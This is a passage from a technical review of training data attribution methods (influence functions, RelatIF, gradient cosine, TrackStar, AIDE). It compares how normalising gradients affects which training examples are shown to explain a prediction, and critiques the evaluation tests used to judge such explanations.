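| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar (unit length, V and mixed R) | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Web text | V only | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Web text | Unit length and V | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| Web text | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Normalizing to unit length made by far the largest difference, especially in the web text, where passages could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. The mixed R mostly improved how often the method found a statement of the fact, but added little to the rise in probability.

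A ranking method that works in a small test can fail in a full search, because a larger collection contains more texts with extreme scores. When the researchers tested TRAK, an earlier method that compares compressed gradients, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per question, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They attribute this drop largely to TRAK not scaling its gradients to unit length and to the function whose gradients it takes.

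The rise in probability is surprising because the one-step test, unlike RelatIF, does not limit the effect on the whole model. Raw influence should therefore have done better on the test, but it did worse. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections also remove noise from the scores. The optimiser may contribute too. Adafactor, whose gradient estimates they used, normally caps the size of each update, so a passage with a very long gradient does not move the parameters proportionally further. If it did so here, the test comes closer to measuring the effect per unit of movement, which is what normalised scores predict.

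A passage can state a fact without strongly affecting the model's answer. BM25, a word-matching search, found statements of the facts more often than TrackStar did, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 in the web text. But training on its top ten passages raised the probability of the answer by only 0.83%, compared with 2.11% for TrackStar's.

Scaling gradients to unit length also leaves some irrelevant passages at the top of the ranking. When the model was asked about the language of "Présent" and answered "English", one of the highest-ranked passages repeated a website notice that an entry was available only in English. Each repetition adds to the gradient in much the same direction, so the passage still has a high cosine similarity after scaling.

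LoGra, the compression method of Choe and colleagues, computes ordinary influence with compressed gradients and does not normalise the scores. They describe using ℓ-RelatIF only for the search with large language models. They tested LoGra's accuracy separately by retraining smaller models up to 1,800 times on images and Wikipedia text, and they mention no normalisation there. Those results support the accuracy of the compressed influence scores, but they do not test the corrected ranking that selected the displayed passages. Chang and colleagues' comparison partly fills this gap. In it, the combination of unit length and R from training data, which they identify with Choe and colleagues' method, clearly outperformed uncorrected gradients.

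### Measuring uncertainty instead of loss

Another way to keep mislabelled examples from dominating is to measure something that does not depend on their labels. Tailor and colleagues use the rise in uncertainty about the model's output on the test input. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is larger when the possible outputs are more spread out.

A trained network gives one fixed output, so it has no such uncertainty. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace it with a simpler statistical model, a Gaussian process, which treats the outputs on different inputs as correlated random quantities. The correlations come from how similarly the outputs respond to changes in the network's parameters. For a single training example, the score is

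information loss = ½ log(1 + c² / (v_test (σ² − v_i)))

where v_test and v_i are the variances of the outputs on the test input and the training example, c is their covariance, and σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. The formula contains no labels, so changing a training example's label does not change its score unless it also changes the trained network.

ℓ-RelatIF turns out to be similar. In a model with one output, an example's gradient is its prediction error times the gradient of the output. The size of the error appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine, so it cancels out. If the Gauss–Newton matrix stands in for the Hessian, what remains is c/√(v_test v_i), with a plus or minus sign. Tailor and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RelatIF selects fewer mislabelled examples and outliers. They describe the result as independent of the label, but the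 sign still depends on it. Changing a label can turn a helpful example into a harmful one.

Information loss has no sign, so it cannot separate training examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it. It also treats uncertain training examples differently from ℓ-RelatIF. Suppose σ² = 1 and v_test = 0.5, and compare a training example with v_i = 0.1 and c = 0.1 to a more uncertain one with v_i = 0.6 and c = 0.2. The ℓ-RelatIF cosine is higher for the first example (0.45 versus 0.37), while information loss is higher for the second (0.091 versus 0.011).

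In this Gaussian model, v_i/σ² is the example's leverage, which measures how unusual its input is. Information loss therefore gives an advantage to examples with unusual inputs, although it removes the advantage of a bad label. An unusual, correctly labelled image could still rank high for many test inputs.

The approach differs more from other methods when it scores groups of examples. Most influence methods add up individual scores, so ten near-copies count ten times. Tailor and colleagues choose examples one at a time and score each by what it adds to those already chosen. This discourages repetition within one explanation, but two explanations can still use the same examples.

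For the removal test, they deleted the selected examples, retrained the model and counted how many previously correct predictions became wrong. They considered only training examples with the same label as the test input, because some methods favour that class. Their scores did best on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, TRAK was nearly as good. On a language task with BERT, an influence function did better than their scores when they removed few examples. They did not test RelatIF or the gradient cosine, so the results do not show whether measuring uncertainty improves on normalising gradients.

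### How far raw and normalised rankings agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of scoring training data, including raw gradients, unit-length gradients and two kinds of adjusted gradients. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks and scored 1,000 randomly chosen documents for each combination.

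How similar the gradient methods appear depends on the measure. Gradient methods, including raw and unit-length gradients, gave largely similar results for which documents resemble one another. Each method's scores also predicted fairly well which of two documents another gradient method would rank higher. But correlations between full rankings, and a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the list, showed weaker agreement and did not show the same clear grouping.

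Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. But for raw and unit-length gradients, much of the agreement on pairs is automatic, because dividing by length never changes a score's sign. If half the documents have positive scores and half have negative ones, about half of all random pairs contain one of each, and both methods must rank the positive one higher. Even if the methods agreed on only half of the other pairs, as expected by chance, they would agree on about 75% of all pairs.

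The pairwise test can also count opposite rankings as agreement. For each test input, it fits a rule that predicts one method's ordering from the other's scores, and that rule can reverse the order. This may be why gradient products and Hessian-adjusted scores predicted each other well even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average. The rankings could be similar for some test inputs and nearly reversed for others.

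An explanation shows only a few top-ranked examples, so agreement on random pairs is little evidence that a user would see the same ones. In the outlier example, raw influence and the cosine agree on the sign of every score but rank different examples first. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that scaling to unit length changed the top ten enough to raise the share of questions with a correct statement from 1.5% to 39.3%.

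The methods differ in what they divide by and therefore in which global effects they remove:

| Method | What it divides by | Global effect it removes | Global effect that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Nothing | Part of the effect of shared directions, through curvature | Long gradients |
| Gradient cosine | Lengths of both gradients | Long gradients | Shared directions |
| θ-RelatIF | Distance the parameters move | Long gradients and large movements along flat directions | Shared directions |
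| ℓ-RelatIF, including its use with LoGra | Square root of self-influence | Long gradients and large typical changes in the losses | Directions shared by the test inputs |
| Renormalised influence function | Length of the training gradient | Long gradients | Large movements along flat directions |
| GAS | Lengths of both gradients at each checkpoint | Long gradients throughout training | Shared directions |
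| Layerwise GAS | Length of each layer's part of both gradients | Long gradients, including those concentrated in a few layers | Shared directions |
| TrackStar | Lengths after adjustment for curvature and common question wording | Long gradients and much of the effect of directions the questions share | Repetitive passages |
| Information loss, single example | Test variance times the gap between label noise and training variance | Large prediction errors | Unusual inputs with high leverage |

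## What is lost when global influence is divided out

A normalised score measures how closely a training example's gradient lines up with the test input's, but not how much the example changes the prediction, so an example with almost no effect can rank first.

Suppose a model has 10,000 training examples and a curvature of 1 in every direction, so the gradient cosine and both versions of RelatIF rank the examples in the same order. The gradient of the loss on the test input is (1, 0).

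| Training example | Gradient | Influence | Cosine | Predicted rise in test loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfectly fitted | (0.002, 0) | 0.002 | 1 | 0.0000002 |
| Less well fitted | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.0001 |

The almost perfectly fitted example ranks first by cosine, although the less well fitted one has 500 times as much influence. The less well fitted example is also related to the test input, because its gradient points mostly in the same direction as the test input's.

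Whether this ranking misleads depends on the rest of the training set. If the almost perfectly fitted example has 500 near-copies, together they affect the prediction as much as the other example does, and any one of them can fairly represent the group. The handwritten zeros that Hammoudeh and Lowd planted among photographs were such a group. If the example has no near-copies, the prediction hardly depends on anything like it, even though it ranks first. The cosine is 1 in both cases, so a user would need to see the combined influence of similar examples to tell the cases apart.

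The reduction in effect can be small in practice. In Barshan and colleagues' digit classifier, RelatIF's top examples kept about 80% of the effect on the test loss. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, compared scores with measured effects for more kinds of model. They continued training finished models with and without a particular example, recorded how the loss on each test input changed, and averaged the results over 100 random orders of the data. They used four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 photographs and sentences classified by sentiment.

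The plain gradient product generally matched the measured changes better than the gradient cosine, although the two were indistinguishable on one of the tabular data sets. This is expected mathematically, because a short stretch of training moves the parameters in proportion to the gradients, so leaving out an example with a gradient twice as long has twice the effect. Wei and colleagues conclude that normalising "is not supported by the theory".

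However, both scores matched the measurements much less well for photographs and sentences than for tabular data. The researchers also tested only 50 or 100 random training examples per task. A sample that small will usually miss the few outliers that dominate a full ranking, so the result is weak evidence about the examples an explanation would show. This may be why Chang and colleagues, who searched whole text collections, found that normalising increased the measured effect of the top ten examples.

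One compromise is to compare gradients by straight-line distance instead of angle. Distance ranks very long gradients low because they lie far from the test gradient. In the case above, the gradient of the less well fitted example lies 0.5 from the test gradient and that of the almost perfectly fitted example lies 0.998 away, so distance ranks the more influential example first. Hanawa and colleagues tested both distance and cosine, and both did better than the dot product.

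Distance between gradients works badly when the model is confident about the test input, because the test gradient is then very short. If the test gradient is (0.01, 0), a training example with gradient (0, 0.01) is only 0.014 away, although it has no influence on the prediction. An example with gradient (0.1, 0) points in the same direction as the test gradient but is 0.09 away.

### Relevance and correctness in the class-outlier study

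Nematov and colleagues studied how class outliers, their term for high-loss training examples that partly resemble another class, affect explanations. They compared influence functions, RelatIF, TracIn and datamodels. The datamodels method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts the output on the test input from which examples each subset contains. Each example's weight in the formula is its score.

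The researchers used two classifiers, each with a small trainable part on top of a large pretrained network. One separated photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, and the other separated spam text messages from legitimate ones, known as ham. They defined five measures:

- Relevance is the average similarity between a test input and the examples in its explanation. For photographs, it is the cosine between the pretrained network's internal representations.
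- Popularity is the probability that a given training example appears in the explanation of a random test input.
- Active domain is the number of different training examples that appear in any explanation, which can also be expressed as a share of the training set.
- Overlap is the number of examples that two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over random pairs of test inputs. Two lists of ten with two examples in common have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11.
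- Correctness is the share of displayed examples that fit a labelling rule planted in the training data, averaged over test inputs to which the rule applies.

With ten examples in each explanation, the results were as follows:

| Method | Relevance | Active domain | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Datamodels | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
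| RelatIF | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

RelatIF's examples resembled the test inputs more closely and recurred less often. Under the other methods, the examples that recurred most usually had a high loss, and the two most frequent photographs were hard even for a person to classify. But RelatIF's lists contained far fewer examples that fitted the planted rules. TracIn also scored poorly on correctness, at 0.4.

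#### How the planted rules work

The researchers planted each rule by changing or adding training messages so that most messages meeting some condition had the same label. Among the messages that meet the condition, followers have the rule's label and breakers have the opposite label. Both count towards correctness. *AIDE*, by Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, uses the same rules and reports the number of followers and breakers, as well as how often the trained model's predictions matched each rule on new messages.

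| Rule | Followers | Breakers | Accuracy on new messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 88 | 22 | 0.83 |
| Messages under 30 characters with a question mark are spam | 157 | about 40 | 0.85 |
| Messages with four digits in a row are ham | 398 | 114 | 0.92 |

About four-fifths of the messages under each rule follow it. If a model learned exactly this proportion, it would give every French message a 0.8 probability of being spam. The loss would then be 0.22 on a message that follows the rule and 1.61 on one that breaks it. In two-class logistic regression, a message that breaks the rule would have a gradient four times as long as one that follows it with the same text. Raw influence would therefore rank rule-breaking messages high, and normalising would remove the advantage their longer gradients give them.

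#### How much the study shows

The study is small, with two binary classifiers and three rules. The researchers measured relevance, active domain and overlap on the photographs but correctness on the text messages, so their main comparison does not show that RelatIF gained relevance and lost correctness on the same predictions.

The active-domain figures are also puzzling. For RelatIF, the value falls from 0.366 with two examples per explanation to 0.15 with ten. The stated definition doesn't allow a decrease, because the longer lists include everything in the shorter ones. The figures would make sense if the researchers had divided by the total number of places in all the lists, and comparisons between methods with lists of the same length would then still hold.

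Correctness counts the examples that match a rule, regardless of how much they affect the prediction. For French test inputs, an English message doesn't count even if it strongly affects the prediction, and a program that returned random French messages would get a perfect score. So RelatIF's low score shows that its lists would make this rule hard to discover, but not that its examples had no effect.

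Nematov and colleagues attribute the low score to RelatIF's "loss-based elimination" of outliers. But RelatIF has no cut-off for loss, and its formula does not include the loss. In two-class logistic regression, a follower and a breaker with the same text get RelatIF scores of equal size and opposite sign, although the breaker's loss is much higher.

Competition from examples with short gradients is a more likely cause. Suppose a French message has a gradient of length 0.8 and a cosine of 0.8 with the test input, while an English message has a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9. The French message has about 71 times as much influence, but the English one ranks higher after normalising. A large training set may contain enough such English messages to fill the list.

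### Ambiguous inputs and the user's purpose

Nematov and colleagues also argue that outliers can be good explanations. If the test input is ambiguous, a similar ambiguous training example may show how the labellers handled such cases, so a method should not suppress it.

One test photograph in the AIDE paper contains both a dog and a fish. Its correct label is "fish", but the model predicted "dog". Some of the training examples that pushed against this prediction were photographs labelled "fish" that suggested a rule that pictures with both animals are labelled "fish". Such a photograph would be a poor explanation for an ordinary picture of a dog, but here it points to a rule that the model had not learned well.

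RelatIF may still return these examples, because two similar ambiguous photographs may have closely aligned gradients. Barshan and colleagues describe an image that their network classified as a bird while also giving a high probability to "plane". They used RelatIF to list the most relevant training examples for each label. The test image looked more like the planes, which suggested that the prediction was wrong. RelatIF can therefore help with an ambiguous input, but this is a single chosen example, like the dog and the fish.

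#### How AIDE chooses examples

AIDE keeps raw influence and uses similarity, rather than division, to remove unrelated outliers. It first sorts the training examples into four groups:

| Effect on the prediction | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Support | Support by contrast |
| Harmful | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

Which groups AIDE shows depends on the user's purpose. It shows the two helpful groups for interpreting a correct prediction, all four for investigating a wrong one, and "support" and "oppose" for clarifying an ambiguous one. The user therefore has to judge whether the prediction is correct before choosing an explanation.

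For ambiguous predictions, AIDE's approach is close to listing examples for both labels, as Barshan and colleagues did. Nematov and colleagues prove that with two classes and the logistic loss, the examples that most oppose one label are the ones that most support the other.

Within each group, AIDE keeps only examples with unusually large influence, meaning scores more than three interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles. If the middle half of the scores ran from −0.01 to 0.01, a helpful example would need an influence above 0.07. The almost perfectly fitted example at the start of this section, with an influence of 0.002, would not qualify. AIDE then looks for the list that maximises

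sum over the list of (0.2 × size of influence + 0.8 × similarity to the test input) + 0.5 × diversity

where diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the examples on the list. It builds the list one example at a time.

Ranking examples by a weighted combination of influence and similarity keeps those with tiny effects off the list, but it can leave out an influential example that does not resemble the test input. Nematov and colleagues chose the weights by trial. Similarity lies between 0 and 1, whereas influence has no upper limit, so the balance between them also depends on the scale of the influence scores.

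#### Tests of AIDE

On the planted rules, the researchers looked for followers among the helpful examples and for breakers among the harmful ones. Each cell gives the share of followers, then the share of breakers:

| Rule | AIDE | Influence functions | RelatIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.59, 0.25 |
| Short question | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.52, 0.74 | 0.22, 0.10 |
| Four digits | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.31, 0.15 |

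AIDE's largest gain over raw influence was on the followers of the short-question rule. However, AIDE selects for similarity, so the test favours it, because messages that meet the same condition tend to be similar. A plain similarity search might also have scored well, but the researchers did not include one.

RelatIF did better on another test, which measured whether similar inputs received similar explanations. On the spam data, the correlation between input similarity and explanation similarity was 0.91 for both RelatIF and AIDE, and 0.79 for influence functions.

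The researchers also showed AIDE's explanations to 33 volunteers, ranging from beginners to experts in machine learning. For a correct prediction, 88% of the more experienced group and 87% of the less experienced group agreed that the explanation helped them understand it. The figures were 88% and 67% for a wrong prediction, and 69% and 73% for an ambiguous one. Between 60% and 80% found the "oppose" examples useful.

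These answers show that most participants liked the format, but not that they understood the model better. The researchers had explained the method beforehand, and each group had a caption on how to interpret it. Participants saw no explanations from other methods, because Nematov and colleagues worried that people would guess the answer the researchers wanted. The study therefore cannot show whether people would prefer AIDE to RelatIF or to the raw ranking.

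### Matching the form of an answer

In language models, a training example can match the test input closely after normalising because the two have answers in the same format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026) tests this by varying the task and the answer format separately. The researchers rewrote five sets of questions, on trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code, in seven answer formats each. The formats fell into three classes: two-way judgements such as true or false, a choice among four options, and JSON, a structured text format.

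This gave 35 data sets. For 64 examples from each, the researchers calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer. They then averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs of examples from two data sets.

Variation within a data set lowers this average, so they divided it by the geometric mean of the average cosines within the two data sets. For instance, if different examples within each data set had an average cosine of 0.2, a raw average of 0.08 between the data sets would become 0.4.

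Across eight models from four families, the corrected cosine was about 0.4 for data sets with the same answer format but different tasks. It was about 0 for data sets with the same task but different classes of format, and also for pairs that shared neither. The pattern held from early in pretraining through later training stages. A science question with a lettered answer could therefore match a trivia question with a lettered answer better than it matched another science question with a true-or-false answer.

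The researchers then examined the training examples chosen by LESS, the data-selection method that ranks by gradient cosine. LESS had picked the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three target tests. None of the pool came from those tests, but each selection contained more than its expected share of the target's own answer format:

| Target test | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Share of the selection relative to the pool |
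|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | Letters | 0.9% | 3.7 times |
| BBH, reasoning problems | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA, questions in several languages | Short answers | 25.1% | 1.9 times |

The MMLU ratio is less dramatic than it looks, because letters made up only about 3% of the selected examples. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. The BBH ratio depends on how one classifies explanations without obvious reasoning phrases, and falls to 1.7 under a broader definition. Format and task vary together in this pool, so the selections alone cannot show that format caused the choices.

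The controlled experiment is stronger evidence, but it covers only English question-answering and one structured format. It also measures average similarity between whole data sets, whereas an explanation shows the few best matches. Two trivia questions about unrelated facts count as the same task, so an average near zero does not rule out a strong match between two examples about the same fact. The loss is also computed only on the answer, so the answer's form is likely to have a large effect on the gradient.

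Similarity in form can be meaningful. The researchers acknowledge that training on examples in the right format often improves test scores. Schoenegger and Roth used raw gradients and three other kinds of representation to find the nearest neighbours of selected training documents, then inspected them by hand. The gradient neighbours often had a similar structure or kind of answer but shared few keywords. In mathematics and coding data, the shared feature could be a way of breaking a problem into steps, which is part of what a model needs to learn. But some groups mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

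A training example can influence a group of predictions with a shared format, yet be neither globally influential nor specific to one test input. To separate these levels in their music models, Han and colleagues first subtracted each training segment's average score over all generated pieces. They then sorted the pieces into 12 groups with similar remaining scores and subtracted each segment's average within the group, leaving the part of the score specific to one piece.

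With the gradient cosine, the group averages accounted for 11% to 21% of the variation in scores, compared with about 2% by chance. The groups had little to do with genre, since two pieces in the same group shared a genre only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

For the plain gradient product, the researchers also tested the part of the score specific to each piece. They deleted the 3,000 segments with the highest specific scores for the pieces generated from one prompt and fine-tuned the models again. In all four models, this lowered the probability of the targeted pieces more than that of other pieces in the same group, on average over 12 prompts. Subtraction also preserves differences in effect size that the cosine discards, so a segment with a tiny influence on every piece still has a tiny score. However, it requires scores for many outputs, and the result depends on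 which ones the researcher includes.

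## How to judge the explanation of a single prediction

Corrections for global influence often improve one property of an explanation but worsen another, so it helps to judge faithfulness, specificity and plausibility separately. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's prediction depends on. It is specific if its examples affect the prediction for this test input much more than predictions for other inputs. It is plausible if readers find it convincing.

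Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose a classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 9, and someone retrains it without each of three training images in turn:

| Training image removed | Change in loss on the test input | Typical change on other inputs | Resembles the test input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mislabelled as 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Smudged 5 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | No |
| Neat 9 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Yes |

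The mislabelled 4 has a real effect on the prediction, but it affects other predictions just as much and looks wrong. The smudged 5 affects this prediction twenty times as much as others, but the effect is still negligible and the image is unconvincing. The neat 9 looks like a good reason for the prediction, but the model would make the same predictions without it, on this input and all others. It is the most misleading of the three because a reader has no cause to doubt it.

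### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues used three tests to evaluate fourteen ways of ranking training examples. They regard the tests as minimal requirements, so failing one counts against a method, but passing all three doesn't prove that its explanations are good.

The model randomisation test checks faithfulness by ranking the training examples for the same test input twice, once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters are random. The rank correlation between the two lists should be close to zero, because a ranking that stays the same when the model changes cannot depend on what the model learned. Rankings based only on the raw inputs have a correlation of exactly 1 and fail. All the gradient-based methods passed, including influence functions, RelatIF and the gradient cosine. But the test is easy to pass. A program that shuffled the training set differently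 for each model would pass, and so would a method that showed the trained model's worst outlier for every input.

The other two tests concern plausibility. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example must have the label that the model predicted. Explaining that a photograph shows a cat because a similar photograph showed a dog seems illogical. Hanawa and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make errors, and argue that illogical explanations could likewise lead users to ignore sound predictions.

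The identical subclass test merges the original classes at random into two new ones and trains the model on the new labels only. If cats and frogs both end up in class A, the top-ranked example for a cat should be another cat, not a frog. Some users might accept the frog because both are animals, but others would not. The random grouping keeps the test from favouring methods that fit one way of sorting the classes.

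The researchers used two image data sets, two text data sets and two tabular ones, with logistic regression and neural networks. They ran each test ten times, each time training a model on part of the data and drawing 500 test inputs. The average shares of test inputs that passed include the following:

| Ranking | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
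| Gradient product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 |

RelatIF scored about twice as high as influence functions on both tests. But on the subclass test, it scored barely higher than the distance between raw inputs, which doesn't use the model. A method can therefore score high on that test just by picking training examples that resemble the input.

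The averages also hide RelatIF's poor results on CIFAR-10, where it passed the identical class test for only 12% of test images with a convolutional network and 13% with logistic regression. A random choice passes this test with probability 1/C when there are C equally common classes, which is 10% here (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024, *DualView*). On the other five data sets, RelatIF scored between 69% and 100%. The gradient cosine scored at least 99% with the same two CIFAR-10 models. The two formulas differ only in the inverse Hessian, so the problem must come from the adjustment for curvature or from errors in estimating it.

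### Why the gradient cosine finds the right class

The gradient cosine's near-perfect class score is almost guaranteed in logistic regression. The gradient for class c is r_c x, where x is the input and r is the prediction error, which leads to the formula described earlier:

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

Hanawa and colleagues attribute the high score to the first factor, which is never negative when the labels match. The form of the errors gives a stronger result. If the model gives an example's label the probability 1 − a, the error has a length of at most √2 × a. This is because the error's entry for that label is −a, and the other entries are zero or positive and add up to a, so their squares add up to at most a².

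When two examples have the same label, the entries for that label contribute a × a′ to r · r′, and the other entries can only add to it. Dividing by the greatest possible lengths of r and r′ gives a cosine of at least 0.5. When the labels differ, the entries for the two labels contribute zero or less, and the cosine is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only if the model gives all the remaining probability to the same third class for both examples.

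A training example from another class can therefore rank first only if its input is much better aligned with the test input. If its error cosine is 0.3 and a same-class example's is 0.9, its input cosine has to be more than three times as high. With two classes, the error cosine is always 1 or −1, so same-class examples rank above examples from the other class as long as the input cosines are positive. The gradient cosine scored 1.00, after rounding, in all six logistic regressions.

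A program that picked a random training example with the predicted label would also get a perfect score. The test also does not check whether the training example's label is correct, so the 4 mislabelled as a 9 passes for every test input that the model classifies as a 9.

The subclass test is harder because the labels no longer identify the original class. All training examples with the same new label have the same error cosine, so only the inputs can separate cats from frogs. Hanawa and colleagues found that the error cosine alone did no better than chance on this test. But the chance level varies between data sets, so an average of 0.753 over several of them is hard to interpret. A method that always finds the right new class and then picks at random would pass 20% of the time if ten original classes were split evenly between two new classes, and 50% of the time if there were four.

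### Testing explanations of wrong predictions

The subclass test includes only test inputs that the model classifies correctly, because if the model puts a cat in the wrong new class, no training example with the predicted label is a cat. The test therefore leaves out wrong predictions, which may be the ones people most want explained. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* warns that evaluations of this kind can be very misleading.

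For a wrong prediction, a mislabelled example may be the best explanation. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes a handwritten digit that a model misclassified after training on partly altered labels. The ten training images that most harmed the correct answer all came from the group with altered labels. For a chest X-ray, only three of the ten did. With a fifth of the labels altered, a random choice of ten would include three or more about a third of the time.

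Yolcu and colleagues test explanations on wrong predictions whose cause is known. They add a fixed mark to some training images of one class, so that the network learns to associate the mark with that class. They put the same mark on test images from the other classes and keep those that the network now assigns to the marked class. An explanation passes if its top-ranked training image has the mark, which a random choice would achieve 3% of the time. This tests whether an explanation is faithful to a known cause, but not whether it is specific to the prediction, because a method could pass by showing the same marked image every time.

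A related test for language models does penalise such repetition. *Select or Project?* (2026) rewords a training example, uses the new version as the test input and checks whether the method ranks the original first. The two versions should change the model in similar ways, so a method that ranks another example higher is unlikely to be reliable. A method that always ranks the same outlier first would pass only when the test input is a rewording of that outlier. But matching a text to its paraphrase is easy, and a search for similar wording might do it equally well.

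### Removing the displayed examples

The most direct test of faithfulness is to remove the displayed examples, retrain the model and see how much the prediction changes. The change means little without a control, because removing any training data can affect a model.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with small language models that learned arithmetic from four kinds of text. The researchers took a model that had just begun to solve the test problems and continued training it without 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of text. They removed either one kind of arithmetic text or a random selection, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

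| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums and products | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

With the code removed, the model solved 139 problems, only nine fewer than with random removal. Without that control, a reader might conclude that removing the code had made the model solve 61 fewer problems.

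The same control works for a single prediction if we measure the loss on the test input instead of the number of problems solved. The random examples should have the same label as the displayed ones. Otherwise the comparison may only show that the model needs examples of the predicted class.

### The linear datamodeling score for one input

Removing the top examples tests one set of deletions. The linear datamodeling score tests whether a method's influence scores predict the effects of many different deletions. For one test input, the calculation goes as follows:

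1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, 1% of the examples.
2. For each subset, retrain the model without it and record how much the loss on the test input changes.
3. Predict each change by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

With five subsets, the score is 0.9 if the method reverses the two smallest changes and orders the rest correctly. Each test input has its own score, though researchers usually average the scores over many inputs.

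A score for a single input needs many subsets, because even worthless predictions would give correlations that vary around zero. With M subsets, the standard deviation of those correlations is about 1/√(M − 1), which is 0.06 for 300 subsets and 0.30 for 12. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues obtained a score of 0.22 from 12 subsets, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Even a high score is weak evidence about the few examples that an explanation shows. If 300 models are each retrained without 1% of the training data, any particular example is missing from only about three of them. The score mainly reflects how well the method predicts the combined effect of hundreds of examples, so ranking the wrong example first would hardly change it.

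The linear datamodeling score also penalises normalised rankings for working as intended. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that when effects are additive, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual changes over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and exact influence scores. In the earlier example with an outlier and two ordinary training examples, the influences on test input A were 6.6, 2.02 and 0.4, and the cosines were 0.77, 1 and 0.20. Using the cosines to predict the effects of deletion would give a correlation of only 0.48, even though both lists come from the same exact gradients. The score is therefore a good test of the influence estimates RelatIF uses, but not of the ranking it produces.

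### Training for one more step

One way to test an explanation without retraining the model is to take one more training step on a displayed example, measure the loss on the test input, and then restore the old parameters. If the example supports the prediction, the loss should fall more than it does after a step on a random example. Chang and colleagues used this test to compare TrackStar with other text search methods.

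As with TracIn, the expected fall in loss for a small step of size η is η g_test · g_i, so the test favours raw scores over normalised ones. It also measures what the model would learn from the example now, which may differ from what it learned from it during training. For the earlier, almost perfectly fitted example with gradient (0.002, 0), a step of size 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0002, while the same step on the less well fitted example lowers it by 0.1. If the first example has 500 near-copies, the model may have learned the prediction from them, but a step on any one of them would barely lower the loss.

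In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave an example out of a single training step, repeat all later steps with the same data and compare the final losses. They then test how well two influence scores predict the difference in loss. One score assumes plain gradient descent, and the other follows AdamW, the optimiser used to train the models, which adjusts the step size for each parameter.

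Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation in every setting, from 0.48 to 0.84 for the language model GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, but only from 0.015 to 0.09 for a small convolutional network at the highest. The errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps remaining after the model saw an example. A single explanation can therefore mix accurate scores for examples the model saw late in training with poor scores for examples it saw early.

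### When the standard changes with the random seed

All removal tests assume that the effect of a training example is stable enough to measure. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* checked this assumption with a small network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The researchers trained models that differed only in their random starting parameters, scored 1,000 training examples for each test image and compared the scores between pairs of models.

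| Score | Rank correlation between models | Overlap in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% |

Two unrelated rankings would share 10% of their top tenth by chance. Leave-one-out retraining, which researchers often use as the standard for judging other scores, had an overlap only slightly above this. Almost half of the gradient cosine's top tenth changed, although its overall correlation was high, and on handwritten letters its overlap was 35%. A stable ranking isn't necessarily faithful to the model, though, since a ranking by pixel similarity, which ignores the model, would not change at all.

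*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than invalid. Training on the same data can produce many different models, so the paper treats the loss on a test input as random, with a distribution over training runs. Removing an example shifts this distribution slightly, and one run with the example and one without it are not enough to detect such a small shift.

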